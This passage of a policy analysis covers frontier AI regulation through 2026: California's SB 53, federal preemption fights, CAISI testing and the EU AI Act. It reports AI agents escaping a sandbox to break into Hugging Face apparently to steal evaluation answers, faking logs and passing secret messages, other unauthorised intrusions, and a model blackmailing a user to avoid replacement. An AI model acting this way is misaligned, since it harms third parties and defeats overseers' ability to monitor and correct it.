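| Can anyone check what they publish? | Partly: false statements are illegal and some staff can report them, but there are no required audits | Partly: a dedicated office can make rules, but the act itself requires no audits |
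| Does a weak policy cost the company anything? | Not by itself | Not by itself, unless the office sets standards |
| Does the law stick to catastrophic risks from frontier models? | Yes, apart from CalCompute, which puts no burden on companies | Yes |
| How far had it got by 30 April 2026? | In force and enforceable for four months | Enacted only |

Both laws do well on transparency and on simplicity and focus, but badly on incentives, the element Anthropic had been least sure how to write. Of the two, only California's could have changed what any company did before the deadline.

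The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law. New York copied large parts of it, as did Illinois after the deadline, including weak points such as the definition of an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

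### SB 53 in its first year

There was little sign of enforcement at first. In February 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. His most visible case then was unrelated to SB 53. It concerned sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

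The same month brought an early allegation that a company had broken the new law. OpenAI had rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. Critics argued that this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not applied, and OpenAI replied that they were misreading the framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on a small website, describes the dispute from the critics' side. It does not prove a violation, and the complaint appears to have led to no penalty. But the dispute illustrates a problem with letting companies write the rules they must follow, since a company that writes an ambiguous rule can later choose the interpretation that suits it.

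SB 53 also did not stop companies from weakening their promises. A company that weakens its framework only has to publish the change and a reason for it. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

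#### The Hugging Face attack

The first big test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined the models to a "sandbox", a computer environment without internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

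This was close to what SB 53's drafters had worried about, yet OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

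KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which is probably too strong. As Arnold and Llerena pointed out, OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to make models escape and attack a real company. They thought the last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. They were also unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

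The San Francisco news site Mission Local later reported that investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer, so the case for mandatory reporting is stronger than it was in July, though still open to argument.

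California officials had taken the opposite view before METR published its findings. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

A duty to report this attack might not have achieved much. A company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI has said it learned of this one from Hugging Face. It told the public less than a week after Hugging Face did. The report would also have needed to include only the date, a plain description, why the event qualified as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A reporting duty would have been more useful for incidents that nobody announced. Reuters later connected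 OpenAI to an undisclosed case in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website, and Mission Local noted that SB 53 did not cover that either.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, since the vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of technical controls. But such an event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about it. The bill's yearly audits would probably have made more difference, because an auditor might have asked how OpenAI was monitoring its sandbox. METR's investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards or its response had been adequate.

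#### California sues OpenAI under older laws

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI had not yet answered these allegations in court at the time.

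The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. This may be because Bonta could ask for at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, whereas the older laws also let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. A nuisance case also doesn't depend on whether the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

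So the largest American enforcement action over a frontier AI accident rests mainly on laws that would have existed even if California had ignored Anthropic's warning. This gives some support to people who argued in 2024 that existing law could deal with AI. The support is limited because those laws were used only after the models had attacked another company, and Anthropic had wanted rules that would prevent such incidents.

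In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which CalMatters described in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

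Outsiders don't know how many incident reports or summaries of internal risks companies have submitted in the law's first year, if any, because California's public records law exempts these documents. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treated basic questions as open, such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on incidents, without naming companies. New York's law takes effect the same day.

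## Why the United States had no federal law at the deadline

On 30 April 2026, no federal statute required American AI companies to publish a safety policy, test their models for catastrophic risks or report an accident. The federal government had a testing centre that companies could choose to work with, presidential orders and plans addressed mainly to its own officials, and proposals that Congress had not acted on.

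Anthropic thought a federal law would be "ideal" but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it wanted state laws as a backstop. For much of the eighteen months after its statement, federal politicians argued about whether to let states pass such laws.

### From reporting duties to voluntary tests

President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

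The immediate loss from cancelling Biden's order was smaller than it looked, because the Commerce Department had never finalised its proposed reporting rule for frontier developers, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lawfare, a legal publication, made the stronger claim that large labs "faced reporting requirements" under the order. A company that wanted lasting rules would still have reason to want a statute, because Biden's successor could cancel the order with a signature. Biden had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which some Republicans in Congress thought he was misusing.

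The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups had asked Congress to write the institute into law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

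Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". But he kept much of the institute's work, including signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is close to Anthropic's own list. He also gave CAISI the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

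On 5 May 2026, five days after the deadline, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined CAISI's testing programme. According to the announcement, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The news site MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities.

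This was more direct verification than anything in California's SB 53. But it required the companies' consent, and nothing in NIST's description suggests that CAISI could stop a release or make a company publish the testers' findings.

### The Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, accepted part of Anthropic's premise. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quoted the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and praised its section on testing frontier models for such risks. The law firm Baker Botts lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the risks the government planned to evaluate. The plan also included a requirement for federally funded research institutions to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

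The White House wanted the government to study the dangers without putting new duties on the companies building the models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies the White House plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favoured light regulation, thought the plan's influence would be limited unless Congress legislated.

The plan also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when distributing AI-related funding. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a much harsher version of this policy.

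### The ten-year ban on state laws

In spring 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority.

Budget reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws to satisfy the rule. Under his version, states would have had to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, but it gave rural states a new reason to object.

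The amount of money at risk was in dispute. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said a revised text still held $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage", according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup (2025) reported that the final version affected only states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money.

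Amodei attacked the proposal in *The New York Times* in June 2025. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He thought the proposal's motives were understandable, but said that without a federal plan it would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He asked for a federal transparency standard under which companies would publish their testing policies and plans for reducing risk. He wanted state laws to be similarly narrow, and said the federal standard could then replace them.

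He also cited one of Anthropic's stress tests, in which its latest model had threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user dropped a plan to replace it. The October statement had cited no evidence of harm by AI systems acting on their own. The test provided some, although in an artificial scenario that Anthropic had set up to provoke bad behaviour.

Reason magazine's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Amodei's proposal would shield Anthropic from competition. Suspicion is fair when an established company asks for regulation, but how much the company gains depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety policy would do little to keep competitors out, particularly if small companies are exempt, but a licence or compulsory testing could be a strong barrier.

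Opposition to the moratorium had grown to include 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. PBS reported that parents whose children had died from online harms also appealed to senators. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. In the early hours of 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

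The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz had little to gain by making his allies cast a losing vote. The vote also wasn't an endorsement of regulating frontier AI. Axios (2025) reported that Republican objectors valued their own states' AI rules and worried about the internet grants. Cantwell's examples of laws worth protecting covered robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

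Still, this was probably the most important thing Congress did for Anthropic's agenda before the deadline. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and New York completed its RAISE Act the following March. A ten-year ban like the House's would very likely have blocked both laws.

### The December order and the March outline

Supporters of a ban kept trying. An attempt to put one into the annual defence bill failed later in 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) recalls. On 11 December Trump turned to his own powers in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

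- The Attorney General was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose some of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
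- Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission was to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a law that would do the same more broadly, while leaving states free to protect children, among other things.

The disclosure standard was the part closest to what Anthropic wanted, but the timetable was slow. If the Commerce Department took its full 90 days, it would publish its list on 11 March 2026, and the commission could then wait until 9 June, after the deadline, before it even began considering the standard.

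Trump's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which doesn't address catastrophic risk. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, so it could have been a target.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order had to work through lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, expected it to face legal hurdles that made its full effect uncertain. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and was still in force on 30 April.

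On 20 March 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was four pages of recommendations rather than the promised draft law. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", and to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what other people do with their models. It also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. States could still enforce general laws, including those against fraud and child abuse.

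The White House asked only that national security agencies be able to understand frontier models' capabilities and plan for any concerns, in consultation with the developers. It did not propose requiring developers to publish safety policies or test results. According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, frontier risks were not a major focus, and the administration seemed to prefer that Congress stop the states from regulating AI development and then leave it unregulated.

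Anthropic's October 2024 wording on preemption had not ruled out a law like the one outlined in March. Such a law would have been federal and uniform, but it would have overridden SB 53 without putting any requirements in its place.

DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the White House hoped to move legislation forward "in the next few months". At the time, less than six weeks remained before the deadline.

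### The bills that stalled

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the toughest proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. They had led the Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei's testimony in 2023.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme, with testers as skilled as real attackers, and required every developer of such a model to take part. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without complying would have been at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

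However, the bill set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release. The department would have sent the company a report on the risks it found, but a company that had cooperated could have released the model anyway. Stricter rules were supposed to come later. The department would have had to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, with options such as licensing. The programme would also have drawn up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

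The drafting was loose in places. Testers would have assessed the risk of a "loss-of-control scenario", which included any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this definition covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Testers would also have looked for damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets", which are well outside the narrow focus Anthropic wanted.

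The bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral as the latest action.

Senator Blackburn's proposal had not reached that stage. On 18 March 2026, two days before the White House outline, she released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI developers, similar to the "reasonable care" required by SB 1047, and would have preempted state laws only where they conflicted with its protections. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

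The table applies the questions drawn from Anthropic's three elements to the federal position at the deadline, and to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for comparison.

| Question | Federal position on 30 April 2026 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies publish a safety policy? | No | No |
| Must they publish test results? | No | No; the results would go to the company, with a summary to Congress |
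| Can anyone check what they publish? | Partly: CAISI can test a model if the company agrees | Yes, the Energy Department could test any covered model |
| Does a weak policy cost the company anything? | No | Not until Congress adopted further standards |
| Does the law stick to catastrophic risks from frontier models? | There was no law to judge | Only partly |
| How far had it got? | Nothing enacted | Introduced and referred to committee |

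Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have had officials check everything, with no duty to tell the public, whereas California's SB 53 made companies publish a great deal that officials could not easily check.

Congress did pass laws on other AI issues. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The annual defence act, which sets rules for what the Pentagon buys, also became law that December, without the ban on state AI laws. Neither law required developers to assess or disclose the catastrophic risks of their models. The conduct punished by the Take It Down Act had identifiable victims and hardly any defenders, whereas a frontier safety law would deal mostly with harm that had not happened yet.

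### Why Congress did not act

Competition with China was often used as an argument against regulation. Trump wrote in the December order that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports a single light national standard partly on these grounds. The argument has some force against compulsory government tests, which might delay a release while Chinese developers caught up, but much less against a disclosure law. Anthropic said SB 53 largely formalised what leading companies already did, so a federal copy would hardly have slowed them. Amodei also wanted to beat China, and in his June article he supported restrictions on exporting AI chips there.

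The worry about a patchwork of state rules was reasonable too, and Anthropic shared it. A start-up that has to follow fifty different laws on hiring algorithms, chatbots and privacy may spend more on lawyers than on engineers. But the only state laws on frontier safety at the deadline were two similar ones aimed mainly at large developers. The case for federal preemption was about other kinds of AI law, but the White House outline would have overridden these two as well.

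Doubts about the evidence are harder to assess, because few of the people involved expressed them directly. The Action Plan accepted that serious risks might be near, but a senator who wanted proof in 2025 could fairly have said it was missing. The Claude spying campaign became public only in November, Claude Mythos Preview came the following April, and the novice biology trial found no clear effect. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had sought only transparency laws in 2025 because it wanted to gather evidence before designing stricter rules. The need for evidence is a good reason to delay strict rules, but it is also the main reason to pass a disclosure law early, because lawmakers would get the evidence through disclosure.

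Many campaigners blamed the industry. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the proposed moratorium on state AI laws an attempted "gift to the tech industry", and WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that some prominent technology leaders had welcomed it. Lobbying probably mattered, as it had in California, but the 99–1 Senate vote to remove the moratorium suggests that the industry could not simply get what it wanted. Stopping a bill is easier than passing one, so the same companies might have been able to block a safety law but not to win a ban on state laws. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic itself lobbied for a federal standard.

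The most convincing explanation is that a federal standard was tied to preemption of state laws. A deal seemed possible because companies and the White House wanted one national rule, safety advocates wanted a binding one, and Amodei had publicly offered to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. But each side wanted the other to concede first. Blackburn told MeriTalk that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" to protect children and privacy. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible, said after the Senate vote that "we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

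Each camp could block the other's bill but could not pass its own. The defenders of state laws also had little reason to compromise, since SB 53 would stay in force if Congress did nothing. A serious federal safety standard might have persuaded them, but the White House did not offer one when it asked for preemption in March 2026. CSET expected members of both parties to resist.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill stalled even though it had no clause overriding state laws, so preemption cannot be the whole explanation. Its sponsors needed the cooperation of a committee chairman who wanted fewer rules, and the bill would have required companies to hand over their most valuable secrets. A modest federal version of SB 53, with or without preemption, would have been a better test of whether Congress was willing to act at all.

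## The European Union and other governments at the deadline

Anthropic's appeal also extended to governments outside the United States. On 30 April 2026 the European Union had probably the most demanding rules on frontier models in the world, but nobody could yet fine a company for breaking them. South Korea had a less extensive law and could not yet fine companies under it either. Britain had promised a law but had not published a draft, and China regulated chatbots closely but had no general AI law.

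Anthropic can take little credit for the European rules, because the EU had already adopted its AI Act when the company issued its warning. The detailed instructions for frontier developers came in July 2025, on a timetable the Act had set.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The Act began as a law about products, and its first draft, from 2021, covered AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The Act treats a model, essentially a set of weights, as a component of a system, and imposes different duties on model makers and system makers.

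The model chapter has two tiers. The lower tier covers all general-purpose models. The European Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. The requirements for this tier have little to do with catastrophes. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

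The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its size and number of users. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one.

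Developers in the upper tier have four more duties under Article 55:

- They must test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks.
- They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

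The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from SB 53, which requires a California developer to describe its safeguards and follow that description. In Europe, a developer breaks the law if its safeguards are too weak for the risk, even if it describes them honestly. The Act leaves the definition of adequate safeguards to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter said independent experts had spent nine months drafting it. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

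Signing is voluntary. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says a company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means". In practice, signatories know roughly what the regulator will look for, while other companies have to devise and defend their own way of showing compliance.

The safety chapter takes a company through a cycle:

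1. **Write a framework.** The company sets out how it will manage systemic risk and who is responsible for it, and gives the AI Office a copy. It defines "risk tiers", mostly in terms of what a model can do, and the safeguards it expects to need at each one.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory has to examine four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others that its own model might pose.
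3. **Measure them.** The company tests the model in a way that draws out its full abilities, and normally brings in independent evaluators too. It can skip the outsiders if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find anybody qualified.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
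5. **Report to the AI Office.** The company submits a report on each model, normally before release, with the test results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It has to update the report as circumstances change.
6. **Keep watching.** After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

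Most of this resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chapter's risk tiers are equivalent to the policy's capability thresholds, and its security rules, like ASL-3, focus on criminals and insiders. Each company also still defines its own tiers, so two signatories could set them at different levels.

The Code differs from Anthropic's 2024 policy in three substantive ways, though. It requires signatories to consider manipulation, for which the policy had no threshold. It normally requires outside testing of the model, whereas the policy provided only for an outside review of procedure. Signatories also send their reports to a regulator with technical staff. The public gets less information than in California, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

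Signatories of the Code include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act, but it remained subject to the Act.

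### Duties first, penalties a year later

Under Article 113 of the Act, the chapter on general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not. The Commission's powers to demand documents, examine models and request changes are in a separate chapter, which applied from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, three months after the deadline. So for the last nine months before the deadline, frontier developers had binding duties in Europe but faced no penalty for neglecting them.

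When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April, the Commission could not yet compel the company to let it examine the model. It had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation, and the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that information requests and access to models would become mandatory only in August.

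The duties had some value even before they carried a penalty, because companies knew when the fines would begin and would have struggled to justify ignoring the rules until then. The delay also gave the Commission time to prepare, and it needed nearly all of that time. It appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists on 1 June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If a simple majority of the panel agrees to issue an alert about a model, the Commission can use its powers to investigate the model, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines took effect only on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

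Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far above SB 53's cap.

It is less clear whether the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that it can't, and that fines are its strongest power. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, as saying the AI Office can "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models". The two views are closer than they sound, because the Act lets the Commission *request* that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Such a request is nearly an order for a company that wants to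 keep selling in Europe, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

The Commission also has few people for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. They have to judge risk assessments written by companies with far more researchers and much better knowledge of their own models.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

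In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect six days before 2 August, when the rules on "high-risk" AI systems were due to start. Lawmakers had fast-tracked it to take effect before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
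| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
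| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. Lawmakers admitted in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

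The Omnibus did not delay Europe's AI law for frontier models, though many people summarized it as a delay to the law. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to read it as a general slowdown in enforcement.

The episode shows a risk of regulating early. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules before anyone had written the standards, then had to change the dates at the last minute. Businesses that had prepared on time bore costs that slower competitors avoided. In its statement, Anthropic wrote at length about the danger of waiting too long but did not mention this risk.

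### The first use of the new powers

The Commission began by requesting information from AI companies, and by early September it had sent requests to more than 30 worldwide. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models. They covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

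By then, AI models had already caused real security incidents. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as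 probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So in early December the EU had neither opened formal proceedings nor fined anyone.

#### What counts as a serious incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, so the EU system worked better than California's on that occasion. Bastians and Herbosch think this was partly luck. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Data theft from a website for AI developers doesn't obviously fit. The closest term is "property", which lawyers usually take to mean physical things.

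The problem arose because legislators wrote the Act's definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code has a similar rule, but neither binds a court.

In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal incident report. It added that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both incidents happened after the reporting duty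 took effect but before the power to fine did.

#### The research exemption

A larger problem for the Commission is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The summer's incidents all happened during tests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face attack therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty. He calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this better because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

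The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply for a model's whole life, starting with "its large pre-training run", and told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, which it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

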